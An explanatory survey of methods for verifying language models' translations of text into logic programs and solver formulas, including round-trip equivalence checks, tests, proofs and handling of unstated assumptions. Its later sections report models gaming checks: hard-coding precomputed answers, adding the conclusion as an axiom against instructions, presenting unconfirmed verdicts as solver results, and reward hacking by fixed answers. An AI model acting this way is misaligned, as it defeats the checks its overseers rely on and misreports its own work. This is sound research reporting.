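Some wrong programs pass the filter. With GPT-4, the system gave no correct answer to 51 of the 230 questions. For 19 of these it had discarded every program, so the failure was detectable. For the other 32 it returned a wrong answer based on programs that had passed. In half of those cases a correct program had also passed but was outvoted. A few of these answers may have been right, because Ni and colleagues found eight wrong labels in the test's answer key and one question that did not match its text. Stronger models leave fewer errors of every kind, and the system reached 93.9% accuracy with GPT-5.2.

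The filter would not help with the lab example. If a question asks whether only Ana, only Ben, both or neither may enter, the program with `on_suspension` makes exactly one option hold, "both". A program made of facts and simple rules always gives a definite answer, right or wrong. This may be one reason filtering changed nothing on three easier benchmarks, though accuracy there was already above 98%.

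### Agreement between samples

Majority voting checks the programs against each other instead of against the text. It works well against slips. A model that confuses `suspended` and `on_suspension` in one attempt will probably use one name consistently in the next, and the vote then keeps Ben out. Some systems also decline to answer when the programs disagree.

Voting can't correct a mistake that the model makes in most attempts. In the table above, the gains from voting stop after about five programs. On ProofWriter, a set of simpler deduction problems, the same method improved from 98.9% with one program to 100% with ten, because the few errors there were mostly random.

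Two programs can also give the same answer while encoding different rules. For example, both can derive that Ana may enter even if only one contains the exception for suspended staff. Comparing the programs themselves would reveal the difference, but it requires a way to decide when two programs mean the same thing.

### Translating back and forth

Classical logic offers such a way. Two formulas are equivalent if no situation makes one true and the other false, and an SMT solver can look for such a situation. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, use this test to check a translation against a copy of itself that has passed through English. Starting from a text x, a language model performs three translations, which the paper calls T1, T2 and T3:

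```
y  = T1(x)       the text becomes a formula
x' = T2(y)       the formula becomes English again
y' = T3(x')      that English becomes a second formula

The rule passes if  not (y = y')  is unsatisfiable.
```

The equals sign means the two formulas have the same truth value. Each translation is a separate call with no memory of the others, so the second formula depends on the original text only through the new English version. Both formulas must use the same fixed list of predicates, because a solver would otherwise treat a renamed predicate as a different one.

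For the lab policy, y would state that anyone who is staff and not suspended may enter. Suppose the intermediate English version loses the exception and reads "All staff may enter". Then y' states that anyone who is staff may enter. Z3 finds a situation that is compatible with y but not with y', a suspended staff member who may not enter, so the rule fails the check.

Now suppose the first translation loses the exception. The second step accurately describes the faulty formula in English as "All staff may enter", the third translates that sentence correctly, and the two formulas match. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the method detects errors that occur in only one of the two formalizations, so it misses an early omission that carries through to both.

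When a rule fails, another call to a model identifies the first translation that went wrong, and the system redoes that step and the ones after it, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tried this on 150 traffic rules and 77 hunting and fishing rules from Texas law, and report the share of rules that passed:

| Rules and model | Before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
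| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |

GPT-5.2 was poor at locating errors. It attributed the error to the first translation in 83% of its diagnoses for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. When Claude made the diagnoses and GPT-5.2 did everything else, the pass rates rose to 90.7% and 94.7%, respectively.

The pass rate can rise without the formulas becoming more faithful. Claude blamed the third translation in more than half of its diagnoses, and repairing that step changes y', the copy used for checking, but not the formula that a user would rely on.

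One of the researchers examined 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed, and found flaws in one of the 14 that passed and three of the 11 that failed. All four flaws were minor, such as a wrong bound. Flaws were more common among the failures, as expected, but the difference could easily be due to chance in so small a sample. Most of the failures were false alarms, in which the original formula was fine and a later translation introduced the mismatch.

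The rules that no repair method fixed included a recurring type, familiar from the lab, that suspends an obligation under some condition. The English version restated the exception as a positive requirement, and the next translation reversed its meaning.

A developer who has a correct reference formula can also use the equivalence test without a round trip, to compare a model's translation directly with the reference, for example when setting a reward in training. Equivalence needs more care for logic programs than for classical formulas, because two programs can give the same answers on one set of facts and different answers on another. The lab's original program and the single fact `may_enter(ana).` give the same answers about who may enter, but they differ once Ana is suspended.

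### Test cases

Programmers usually find silent errors by running a program on cases with known results. The test "Ben may not enter" would expose the faulty lab program. But tests cover only the cases that someone thought of. If the model that misread the text also writes the expected results, those results will probably contain the same misreading.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, combine tests with translation back into English. Their system, Monty, turns comments in Java code into assertions, which are conditions that a computer can check while the code runs. One comment concerns a method that inserts an element into a list: if the index is valid, the value at that index afterwards will be the inserted element. Monty handles it in four steps:

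1. A language model writes several candidate assertions.
2. A test generator runs the code on many inputs. It shows whether each candidate compiles, whether evaluating it causes a crash, and whether it holds.
3. The model describes each candidate in English, and a second call compares the description with the comment clause by clause and gives it a score between 0 and 1. Monty drops candidates that average below 0.6.
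4. Monty keeps the highest-scoring candidate that held in the tests and the highest-scoring one that did not. It then looks for a case in which they differ and asks the user which result is right.

In the example, step 3 eliminates a plausible-looking candidate that requires the index to be less than the length of the list, which wrongly excludes insertion at the end. The last two candidates differ only when the inserted element is null, Java's marker for a missing value.

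A candidate assertion that fails the tests can still be worth keeping because, as Liu and colleagues point out, a comment may describe what the code should do while the code does something else. A system that kept only assertions that hold would adjust the comment to fit the bug, which is another form of silent correction.

The experiments tested Monty on 541 comments for 22 Java classes. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a fairly small model, the share of returned assertions that were correct rose from 75% to 91.6% on one set of comments and from 64% to 85% on another. The gains were smaller for stronger models. A program that knew the correct assertion answered in place of a user, so the experiments do not measure how often real people would answer step 4 correctly.

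Questions like the one in step 4 would suit logic programs well. If two candidate programs for the lab policy differ over the exception, a solver can find a case where they give different answers, and the system can ask the user, "May a suspended staff member enter?" The user can answer without reading Prolog.

### Proving properties of a program

A proof can cover every possible input, where tests cover only some. In *Case study*, Mesnard, Marianne and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 solve the first 33 of the Ninety-Nine Prolog Problems, a well-known exercise collection. Claude wrote each program and its tests, then stated properties of the program and proved them in LPTP, a proof checker for Prolog.

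For every exercise, Claude had instructions to look at the same general properties, including whether the program always finishes, whether its results have the right type, whether a result exists, and whether there is only one. Claude could usually state and prove these without help, but it nearly always needed a hint from the researchers for properties that express the program's purpose.

In the first exercise, finding the last element of a list, the hint was a question about how the program relates to `append`, Prolog's predicate for joining lists. Claude answered with a theorem that X is the last element of a list exactly when adding X to the end of some list gives that list. For an exercise about prime factors, the researchers described in English what they wanted. Claude then proved that the program's output is in ascending order, contains only primes, has the original number as its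 product, and is the only possible output.

The set had 58 procedures in 150 lines of Prolog, with 508 tests and 257 lemmas. The proofs took about 11,800 lines, or nearly 80 for each line of code. Each exercise took between 15 minutes and several hours. Because LPTP restricts the language, the programs could not use Prolog's built-in arithmetic and had to represent 2 as `s(s(0))`, the successor of the successor of zero.

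LPTP checks that a proof is valid, but not that the theorem expresses what the exercise asked for. The faulty lab program illustrates the problem. It always finishes, it admits only staff, and it gives one answer for each person, so it has all the general properties one might ask of it. It even satisfies a property that seems to capture the policy:

```
for every x:  if suspended(x) holds, then may_enter(x) fails
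```

The program has this property because its only suspended person is Cara, and the rule keeps her out. Ben's suspension is recorded under another name, so the theorem doesn't apply to him. To notice this, someone who knows the policy would have to read the theorem together with the facts. Mesnard and colleagues read every file this way, examining the code and the stated properties by hand as well as rerunning the tests and the proof checker.

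## Assumptions the text leaves unstated

Suppose the lab's records include one more person, Dana, who is a contractor. The program gains one fact:

```
contractor(dana).
```

The policy admits staff unless they are suspended, but leaves open whether contractors like Dana count as staff. Prolog and clingo conclude that Dana may not enter, because they can't derive `staff(dana)` and treat anything they can't derive as false. In classical logic the answer is "unknown", even with the longer list of formulas that settled Ana's and Ben's cases, because those formulas are consistent both with Dana being staff and with Dana not being staff. A language model answering in plain English will often assume that contractors are staff, or that they aren't, and give a definite answer.

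An ASP program can also leave the question open, with a choice rule:

```
{ staff(X) } :- contractor(X).
```

The program then has two stable models, and Dana may enter in only one of them. But whoever writes the program must first notice that the text omits something. Even if every line of the program matches the text, the answer can still depend on that omission.

### Contract clauses under a strict definition

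Contracts leave many assumptions unstated. *ContractNLI* (Koreeda and Manning, 2021) compares 607 non-disclosure agreements with the same 17 statements, such as "Some obligations of Agreement may survive termination." Annotators marked whether each contract implied, contradicted or did not mention each statement.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, relabelled part of this dataset using definitions that a solver can test. P is the contract text and H is the statement:

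```
entailment:      P and (not H) cannot both be true
contradiction:   P and H cannot both be true
neutral:         everything else
```

The label "neutral" covers statements on a different subject from the clause and statements that follow from it only with an extra assumption. For example, one clause allows the recipient to use confidential information "solely for the purpose for which it was disclosed". The statement that the recipient may not use the information for purposes other than those stated in the agreement follows from this clause only if the agreement states the purpose of the disclosure, so its strict label is neutral.

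Under the new definitions, 71 labels changed from entailment to neutral and 18 from contradiction to neutral. Another 18 moved out of neutral, and two switched between entailment and contradiction. The paper's totals imply that there were originally 210 entailment labels, so about a third of them became neutral. (The text gives the number of relabelled examples as 400, but the table adds up to 500.)

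Two annotators agreed on 81.0% of the labels. Most of their disagreements were about whether a statement was entailed or neutral, and a logician made the final decision. The researchers then rewrote some of the neutral statements so that they no longer needed the missing assumption, which brought the dataset to 610 examples.

### Models add assumptions, solvers withhold conclusions

Wang and colleagues tested five models on these examples: Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model classified the examples in four ways:

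- **Guidelines:** The model reads the annotators' guidelines and picks a label.
- **Structured prompt:** The model receives the instructions for translating the text into logic, but returns only a label.
- **Model judges formulas:** The model translates the text into first-order logic and then works out the label from its formulas.
- **Z3 judges formulas:** The model translates the text, and Z3 determines the label.

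| Method | Claude | DeepSeek | GPT-OSS | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | 63.1% | 68.4% | 66.0% | 65.1% | 55.9% |
| Structured prompt | 53.2% | 62.2% | 58.8% | 61.5% | 40.0% |
| Model judges formulas | 83.0% | 64.2% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 58.6% |
| Z3 judges formulas | 74.5% | 45.3% | 60.3% | 48.3% | 42.1% |

A system that always answered "neutral" would score 48%. Z3 scored lower than that with formulas from DeepSeek and Llama, partly because many of their programs were unusable. After three rounds of repair, 23.6% of DeepSeek's programs still failed to run or had contradictory premises, and these counted as wrong answers. Excluding those programs, DeepSeek's accuracy with Z3 would be about 59%.

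Every model was more accurate when it judged its own formulas than when Z3 judged them. This is weaker evidence for the models' logic than it seems, because the models sometimes reported a verdict that Z3 did not return for the same formulas. Claude's result is also uncertain because the paper's figures conflict. The accuracy table implies that Z3 was wrong on 25.5% of examples when it used Claude's formulas, but the breakdown of errors by type adds up to only 12.0%. The lower figure would put Z3's accuracy at 88%, above that of Claude's own judgement.

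The types of error differ more clearly between the methods. This table gives the two most important types as a share of all examples:

| Model | Neutral called entailment: guidelines | Neutral called entailment: Z3 | Entailment called neutral: guidelines | Entailment called neutral: Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 20.3% | 3.9% | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek | 12.1% | 1.1% | 9.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-OSS | 17.4% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 18.1% |
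| Qwen | 25.9% | 12.6% | 1.3% | 14.9% |
| Llama | 30.4% | 11.3% | 4.2% | 27.3% |

When the models worked from the guidelines alone, they often drew conclusions from the contract that did not strictly follow. Claude did this on about 42% of the neutral examples, although the guidelines ruled out assuming legal knowledge or common business practice. Z3 made this mistake less often, whichever model wrote the formulas, but it more often failed to confirm a conclusion that did follow, because the formulas lacked something the derivation needed. Confusing entailment with contradiction was rare under all four methods.

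### Axioms that models invent

If Z3 finds an entailment where the correct label is neutral, the translation has usually changed or added something. Wang and colleagues found that models added axioms (statements the solver takes as given) that had no basis in the contract.

In one example, a clause requires either party to return all materials on request, and the statement is that the receiving party may keep some confidential information afterwards. The model's formulas included permissions, return obligations and survival clauses (terms that keep an obligation in force after a contract ends) that were not in the clause. Other translations included the assumption that a disclosure would cause harm.

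The equivalent in the lab program is one extra line:

```
staff(X) :- contractor(X).
```

With this rule, Prolog lets Dana in. The rule is plausible, so a second model checking the program might not flag it, and ten samples from the same model might all contain it.

The study's instructions may have encouraged such additions, so some of the errors may come from models doing what the prompt asked. The translation prompt asked models to write down assumptions that hold in the context of a contract, while the labels allowed no assumptions. The structured prompt included the same instructions, and all five models classified neutral examples as entailed more often with it than with the guidelines alone. Llama's share rose from 30.4% to 42.9%.

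### Whether the stricter answer is better

Lawyers routinely rely on background assumptions. Wang and colleagues note, for example, that lawyers generally read a contractual obligation as excluding illegal conduct even if the contract doesn't mention it. A solver would need that assumption as an explicit formula. In *Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic*, Wang and Gilpin (2026) describe the two as "different modes of reasoning", not different levels of rigour. Both also worked on the contract study, and they don't regard the original labels as mistakes.

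Some of the 71 changed labels may depend on text elsewhere in the contract rather than on unstated legal knowledge. Koreeda and Manning's annotators judged whole contracts, which average about 78 sentences and list items. Wang and colleagues worked with excerpts and left reasoning over whole documents for later work. In the example about the purpose of a disclosure, a clause outside the excerpt may well define that purpose and so supply the missing premise.

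The strict labels also involve judgement. Under the guidelines, "the company must disclose information to affiliates" entails that it may do so. Few people would disagree, but a program with separate predicates for "must" and "may" needs a rule connecting them. Another clause covers all information disclosed, "regardless of the way or form". The researchers still labelled as neutral the statement that confidential information may include information conveyed verbally, because they thought it needed an extra assumption. Many readers would say that the clause plainly covers speech. The annotators agreed only 81% of the time, so small differences in accuracy between methods mean little on this dataset.

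The better answer depends on how it will be used. A door lock must open or stay shut, and refusing Dana is a sensible default. Someone reviewing the policy would learn more from "unknown", especially if the system also identified the fact that would settle the question.

### Asking the model for the missing premise

The simplest way to supply an unstated assumption is to have the model add it during translation. *VERUS-LM* (2025) describes a system that prompts the model to consider implicit and commonsense knowledge when it writes formulas. The solver then can't distinguish the model's additions from the content of the text. *VeriCoT* (2025) presents a system that checks step-by-step reasoning and keeps the added premises visible, so a user or a second model can inspect them.

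Inspecting a model's premises matters because it can produce one for almost any conclusion. It could as easily explain why contractors are staff as why they aren't. Two papers study enthymemes, which are arguments with an unstated premise. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), DeepSeek wrote premises that led from a starting statement to a claim, and others that left the claim unsupported or contradicted it. In *Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (2026), the prompt told the model whether the claim should follow or be contradicted, and the model wrote one or six connecting steps to match.

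A solver can narrow the question first. A different group, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning*, built a system called SSR that does this when a question has more than one possible answer. For Dana it would work as follows:

1. Z3 finds that the formulas are consistent with Dana entering and also with Dana not entering.
2. The system tries out values for other statements and finds that if `staff(dana)` is true, only one answer remains.
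3. It looks for a fact that would imply `staff(dana)`. If the policy had a rule that everyone on the payroll is staff, it would choose `on_payroll(dana)` instead.
4. The language model checks whether the text or common sense supports that one fact. If so, the system returns the corresponding answer. Otherwise the result stays "unknown".

This leaves the model with a narrower question than whether Dana may enter, but the model can still guess the answer. SSR also works only when a single missing statement would answer the original question.

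SSR was tested on 200 problems from each of four datasets. FOLIO relies most on implicit common knowledge, so it should benefit most from SSR's search for missing facts. On FOLIO, SSR scored 78.1% with GPT-5.4, against 76.4% for Logic-LM, the 2023 system. With GPT-4o it scored 75.2%, slightly below Logic-LM's 76.1%. SSR was not tested without the search, so the search's contribution is unknown.

### Minimal correction sets

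When a set of statements is contradictory, a minimal correction set is a group of statements whose removal makes the rest consistent, with no unnecessary members. Suppose a model's answer about Dana contains three claims:

1. Dana is staff.
2. Dana is not suspended.
3. Dana may not enter.

Each claim is compatible with the policy, but the three together are not. Removing any one restores consistency, so there are three minimal correction sets, each containing one claim.

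*VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) uses correction sets to correct a model's answers. It splits an answer into separate claims and sends those about logic, arithmetic and time to Z3. A panel of language models judges claims that are vague, uncertain or based on common sense. If the claims contradict each other, VERGE ranks them by confidence and adds them one at a time to the given text. It keeps each claim that Z3 finds consistent with those already kept and puts the others in the correction set. The model then rewrites its answer using this feedback, for up to three rounds.

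With 20 claims, this takes 20 solver calls, whereas checking every combination would take about a million. But the result depends on the order of the claims. If VERGE ranked the claims about Dana from 1 to 3, it would reject the third, and the model would probably conclude that Dana may enter. The unsupported claim that Dana is staff would go unquestioned.

VERGE gives less credit to claims that the text allows but doesn't imply. Proven claims score 1.0, claims that the panel supports 0.9, possible claims 0.7 and contradicted claims 0. The score for the whole answer is:

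```
score = mean × max(0.5, 1 − standard deviation / (mean + 0.01))
```

An answer passes if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims are consistent. An answer with four proven claims and one that is only possible scores about 0.8, so an assumption about Dana could pass if the rest of the answer were sound.

The paper's opening illustration shows how easily an unsupported claim can be mistaken for a false one. Given a text stating that cats are mammals and Felix is a cat, the model adds that Felix barks. The illustration gives Z3's result as "unsat" on the grounds that no axiom supports barking. But nothing in the text rules out a barking cat, so the claim is possible by the paper's definitions.

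These are the scores with GPT-OSS-120B, next to those for chain-of-thought prompting without a solver.

| Benchmark | Chain of thought | VERGE without correction sets | VERGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 32.0% | 80.7% | 84.7% |
| ProofWriter | 52.4% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
| ZebraLogic | 84.0% | 88.9% | 91.0% |
| Law school admission test | 87.8% | 83.0% | 91.7% |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | 38.4% | 54.1% | 58.9% |
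| Humanity's Last Exam | 14.2% | 21.0% | 30.5% |

The 32.0% on FOLIO is no better than guessing among three answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 70.4% there with the same method, so that comparison probably makes VERGE look better than it is. Correction sets added between 1 and 10 points. Their largest gain on a pure logic task was on the law school questions, but a version that told the model only that its answer was contradictory scored 89.2% there, so the exact sets may add only two or three points on those questions.

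Sending commonsense claims to the panel also helped. When Singh and colleagues sent every claim to the solver Z3 instead, the score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, fell from 30.5% to 15.2%. They suggest that a solver may reject valid commonsense reasoning because an axiom is missing.

### Putting the question to a person

VERGE produces correction sets only when there is a contradiction, and it returns them to the model. Dana's case is missing a premise but has no contradiction. Wang and colleagues propose adapting the technique so that the solver finds the smallest set of axioms that, when added, would change a verdict from neutral to entailment or contradiction. A lawyer would then decide whether to accept them.

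To find unstated assumptions, the system would combine the policy, the negation of "Dana may enter" and a list of candidate assumptions, then look for the smallest group of assumptions that creates a contradiction. If the formulas already establish that Dana isn't suspended, the single assumption that contractors are staff is enough. A language model could supply the candidates, but the list must exclude the conclusion, "Dana may enter". Otherwise the system could prove the conclusion by assuming it.

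Wang and Gilpin suggest asking the lawyer whether standard contract law or the context of the contract implicitly establishes the assumption. If the lawyer says yes, the assumption becomes a premise, and if not, the answer confirms that the contract leaves the matter open. They expect clauses that need a long or complicated set of assumptions to be hard to interpret. Neither paper reports testing the idea with lawyers. A long contract could require too many questions, since about a third of the original entailment labels in the study turned out to need additional assumptions.

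Amazon Web Services, where most of the VERGE researchers work, already offers a simpler version commercially, a tool that checks claims against a set of formal rules. According to the AWS documentation page *AutomatedReasoningCheckSatisfiableFinding*, when claims could be true or false depending on assumptions missing from the input, the tool can return one example scenario in which they are true and one in which they are false. For Dana, the scenarios would differ in whether she is staff, and a person at the lab could then answer that question.

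## Answers the model gives without the solver

A system can include a solver and still return an answer that the language model worked out alone. A reasoning model may solve the furniture puzzle, for example, during its working-out and then write this program:

```
match(bonita,325,poplar).
match(yvette,275,sandalwood).
match(tabitha,225,ash).
```

Clingo prints these facts as the only answer set, and they are the right solution. But the program contains none of the clues, so clingo has not checked the solution against them. If the model had mixed up two of the woods, clingo would have printed the wrong solution in the same way.

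### Constants in place of constraints

*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give answers without the solver. Three reasoning models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) wrote 2,000 programs for logic puzzles, block-stacking problems and two kinds of scheduling problem. Some programs were for Z3 or a planner, and others were in ordinary Python, where the model has to program the search itself. The prompt told the models to formalize the problem and leave the solving to the program.

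In 85% of cases the model tried out values for the unknowns during its working-out anyway, and in 77% it reached a complete answer. Most of this effort was wasted, because the program usually computed the answer again. Of the 1,791 programs that ran, 163 took something from the answer the model had already found. The last column covers cases where that earlier answer was wrong:

| What the program does | Programs | Correct despite a wrong earlier answer |
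|---|---|---|
| Prints the earlier answer | 47 | 0 of 19 |
| Fixes part of it and searches for the rest | 88 | 1 of 13 |
| Searches in an order that leads to it | 28 | 2 of 2 |
| Searches independently | 1,628 | 32% of 84 |

A furniture program of the second type might contain all the clues plus the line `:- not match(bonita,325,poplar).`, which leaves clingo 4 of the 36 arrangements to search. If the model was wrong about Bonita, any answer set clingo returns will be wrong too.

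Tests that check only the output cannot detect a copied answer if it is correct, and all 26 programs that printed a correct earlier answer passed. However, 40 of the 47 programs that printed their answer were Python programs that GPT-OSS wrote for a single dataset, so models rarely copied a whole answer into a program for a real solver. Amonkar and colleagues could not study Claude, GPT-5 or Gemini because the developers of those models release at most a summary of the reasoning.

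When the earlier answer was wrong, 37 of the 84 independent programs printed the same wrong answer. In some of these cases the model had probably misread the problem, which affected both its own solution and the constraints it wrote.

Warning the models not to solve the problem themselves reduced how often they did so by only about a quarter. On one dataset, two versions of the warning cut GPT-OSS's printed answers from 40 to 0 and 1, but the number of programs that hard-coded part of the answer rose from 11 to 15 with one version and fell to 7 with the other.

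Hiding the values worked much better. The researchers replaced every name, time and place in the scheduling problems with a placeholder such as `Person1` or `T1`, and the program received the real values only when it ran. This removed 97% of the solving from the models' reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, which is within the margin of error, but GPT-OSS gained 16 points on the dataset where it had copied many answers.

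The method needs a problem whose values separate cleanly from its rules, and the researchers tried it on only two datasets. The lab policy would qualify, because a model could write the rule for `may_enter` without seeing the list of staff and suspensions. The model then could not write `may_enter(ana).` as a fact.

### The conclusion as an axiom

When the task is to decide whether a conclusion follows, a model can bypass the solver by adding the conclusion itself to the premises.

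In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) looked for cheating by GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. The models translated 303 logic problems into Lean and tried to prove the conclusion or its opposite. The researchers found no systematic cheating when the models wrote the translation and the proof in one pass. In one test, they told the models which answer to prove, and ran every problem with both the conclusion and its opposite as the assigned answer. The models usually reported failure when the assigned answer was wrong.

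The result was different when the model wrote the translation first and the proof in a separate step. Although the instructions for the second step included "Do NOT modify the axioms or theorem statement", GPT-5 added axioms in 107 of 909 attempts. The researchers set aside two of these because the problems were faulty. In 59 of the other 105, GPT-5 added the conclusion itself as an axiom. It tended to add axioms after a proof attempt had failed.

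A simple program can catch a model that changes the axioms during the proof step by comparing them before and after. This check would not have caught DeepSeek-R1's errors, because the model almost never changed the axioms in the second step but sometimes got them wrong in the first. One problem has the premise that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof also needs a statement that the last summer Olympics were in Tokyo. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise as if it were about the last summer Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion, and reported "True".

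GPT-5 translated the same premise correctly, failed to prove the conclusion, and added it as an axiom. It then identified the axiom as illegitimate and so answered "Uncertain", but the correct answer was "True".

### Verdicts that no solver returned

A model can also report a solver's result when no solver has run. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) defines a fabrication as a run in which no tool returned any output but the final answer presents an action or result as coming from a tool. A fixed rule can find such cases by comparing the answer with the log of tool calls. For example, if an agent claims a result from PrologMCP, its log should contain at least one `run_goal` call.

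The contract study by Wang and colleagues describes a related failure, which it calls scope laundering. Models that judged their own formulas sometimes answered "entailment" or "contradiction" when running the code in Z3 gave "neutral". The rate ranged from 15.3% for GPT-OSS to 52.5% for Qwen. Excluding unusable programs lowered Qwen's rate to 28.6%.

The researchers interpret this as informal reasoning that the model presents as the result of running code. But the models apparently could not run code. They wrote the Z3 programs, and the researchers' software executed them and returned any error messages. A model that had to give a verdict itself could only work through the formulas in text. The finding therefore shows that models often draw conclusions from their own formulas that Z3 does not confirm, but not that they would ignore a solver they could use.

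A verdict that Z3 does not confirm may still be right about the contract. Where the formulas lacked a premise that Z3 needed, the model probably supplied it from the text or from general knowledge, so anyone who checks only the formulas will not find the reason for the verdict.

The percentages probably refer to a smaller group of cases, not to all examples. Only 15.6% of Qwen's programs were unusable, so leaving them out could not reduce a share of all examples from 52.5% to 28.6%.

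The study also counted cases where Z3 correctly found an entailment or a contradiction that the model missed. The rate ranged from 0.7% for GPT-OSS to 4.4% for Claude. The models tended to overlook constraints that were only implicit in the formulas, such as a general rule nested inside a statement that something exists. Claude's rate may be higher only because all of its programs were usable, which gave Z3 more chances to be right.

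### When a model doubts the solver

Even models that run code may not use the result. *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools* (2025) reports that reasoning models often did not rely on the output of a Python interpreter and repeated the calculation by hand. The paper's remedy was to insert hints such as "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations" into the model's reasoning, and to leave examples of this behaviour out of the training data.

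That advice suits arithmetic, but it would be risky for logic programs, because a program may misstate the problem. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) gives an example in which a model had to place seven stars on a grid so that each row and column has exactly one and no two stars touch. The model's first program returned "Unsolvable". The model rejected this result because the puzzle has a solution by design, rewrote the program and got the correct answer.

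The first program did not allow a star in any cell. The model wrongly traced the error to the rule about touching stars, but it also rewrote the row and column rules, where the mistake was. Because it changed the program instead of replacing the answer, the final solution still came from the solver.

### What a model learns when only the answer counts

Training can teach a model to bypass the solver. In *Training Language Models to Use Prolog as a Tool*, Mellgren, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model with 3 billion parameters, to solve school arithmetic problems by writing Prolog. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each problem several times and training makes higher-reward attempts more likely.

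They compared four prompts. A minimal prompt gave a template for the answer, and a structured one asked for numbered steps and modular code. A declarative prompt required a named predicate for every number in the problem, and a reflective one asked the model to review its reasoning before writing code. They also compared three reward schemes:

- **Basic:** The model earns most for a correct result, with smaller rewards for Prolog syntax and the required layout.
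- **Similarity:** The scheme adds a reward for resembling a reference program.
- **Structure:** The scheme also rewards helper predicates and arithmetic constraints, and cuts that reward to a fifth if the program assigns a fixed number as the answer. The weight on correctness grows during training.

The trained model ran in four modes. In the first it made one attempt, and in the second it made up to 20, stopping when one returned a number. In the other two it worked as an agent that received Prolog's output and revised its program, either in one continuous conversation or with a fresh start whenever it got stuck.

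The highest accuracy was 89.87% on 375 validation problems, with the structured prompt, the basic rewards and up to 20 attempts. Only 1.60% of those programs were properly structured, which required at least one helper predicate and one arithmetic constraint. In a typical case, Louise needs 60 cakes. She has baked half of them, bakes half of the rest today, and will bake a third of what is left tomorrow. The model worked out in English that 10 would remain, and wrote:

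```
solve(C) :- C = 10.
```

A program that does the arithmetic in Prolog could look like this:

```
:- use_module(library(clpq)).
cakes_needed(60).
solve(Left) :-
    cakes_needed(N),
    { A = N / 2 },
    { B = A / 2 },
    { Left = B - B / 3 }.
```

Both print 10, but only the second shows a reader where a mistake might be.

Mellgren and colleagues state that the structure scheme raised the share of properly structured programs from 49.60% to 94.67% under the declarative prompt. In their results table, however, both figures belong to the basic scheme. The first is for one attempt and the second for up to 20, and accuracy rose with the extra attempts too, from 34.40% to 66.93%. The effect of the structure scheme is visible when the number of attempts stays the same. These are the results with up to 20:

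| Prompt | Accuracy, basic | Accuracy, structure | Structured programs, basic | Structured programs, structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 85.33% | 82.93% | 0.27% | 0.00% |
| Structured | 89.87% | 83.73% | 1.60% | 89.60% |
| Declarative | 66.93% | 62.40% | 94.67% | 90.40% |
| Reflective | 88.53% | 87.73% | 1.33% | 91.47% |

Under the declarative prompt, the structure scheme lowered both accuracy and the share of structured programs. It worked as intended under two other prompts, but still lowered accuracy. With the structured prompt, the drop was 6 points, or 21 points with only one attempt. With the reflective prompt, it was less than one point, or 3 of the 375 problems. The paper describes a trade-off between accuracy and programs that people can audit, but the reflective prompt nearly avoided it.

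The structure measure can also miss hard-coded answers. A program with an unused fact and the line `solve(X) :- {X = 10}.` has one helper predicate and one constraint, so it counts as properly structured. The penalty for fixed numbers discourages such programs during training, but the published shares of properly structured programs don't exclude them.

Mellgren and colleagues call the copied answers a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The researchers' own instructions are part of the cause. The template in the minimal prompt has the final number as the body of `solve`, which may explain why that prompt produced almost no structured programs under any scheme. After a failed run, agents also receive a message instructing them to change their answer to `{X = final_number}`.

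In one test, the trained model answered multiple-choice questions on science and engineering by choosing an option itself and writing a Prolog program that only returned that option's number. It scored up to 58.13%, but this score doesn't measure its ability to reason in Prolog.

### Rewarding the right formula

Sun and Meel train models to write programs that match the problem as well as give the right answer. Their training problems come from SAT-Bench, whose makers generated logical formulas and had a language model turn each one into a short story with conditions. The question is always whether all the conditions can hold together. For each problem the model has to use one of five solvers, chosen at random, and its reward is the sum of these parts:

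| What the system checks | Reward |
|---|---|
| The answer is in the required format | 0.1 |
| The answer is correct | 1 |
| The answer is "I don't know" | 0 |
| The answer is wrong | slightly below −1 |
| The last program runs and uses the assigned solver | 0.1 |
| The program's formula is equivalent to the true one | 1 |

Since every answer is yes or no, guessing gets a slightly negative correctness score on average, so a model that doesn't know the answer does better to say so. For the last part, Z3 runs the same equivalence test that others use to check round-trip translations.

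In one of the paper's examples, three scientists run experiments. Let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for the success of one particular experiment each by Anna, Ben and Clara. The true formula has four conditions:

```
c or not a
c or not b
not c or not b
c or b
```

The model's program left out the first condition and still received the full reward. The second and fourth conditions together force *c* to be true, which makes the first redundant, so the two formulas are equivalent.

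After this training, Qwen3.5-9B, a model with about 9 billion parameters, answered 97.2% of the test problems correctly, and 94.0% of its formulas were equivalent to the true ones. Without the equivalence reward, the figures were 91.2% and 80.6%. This 10.6-point gap suggests that at least one answer in ten was right although the formula was wrong, which happens easily when there are only two possible answers.

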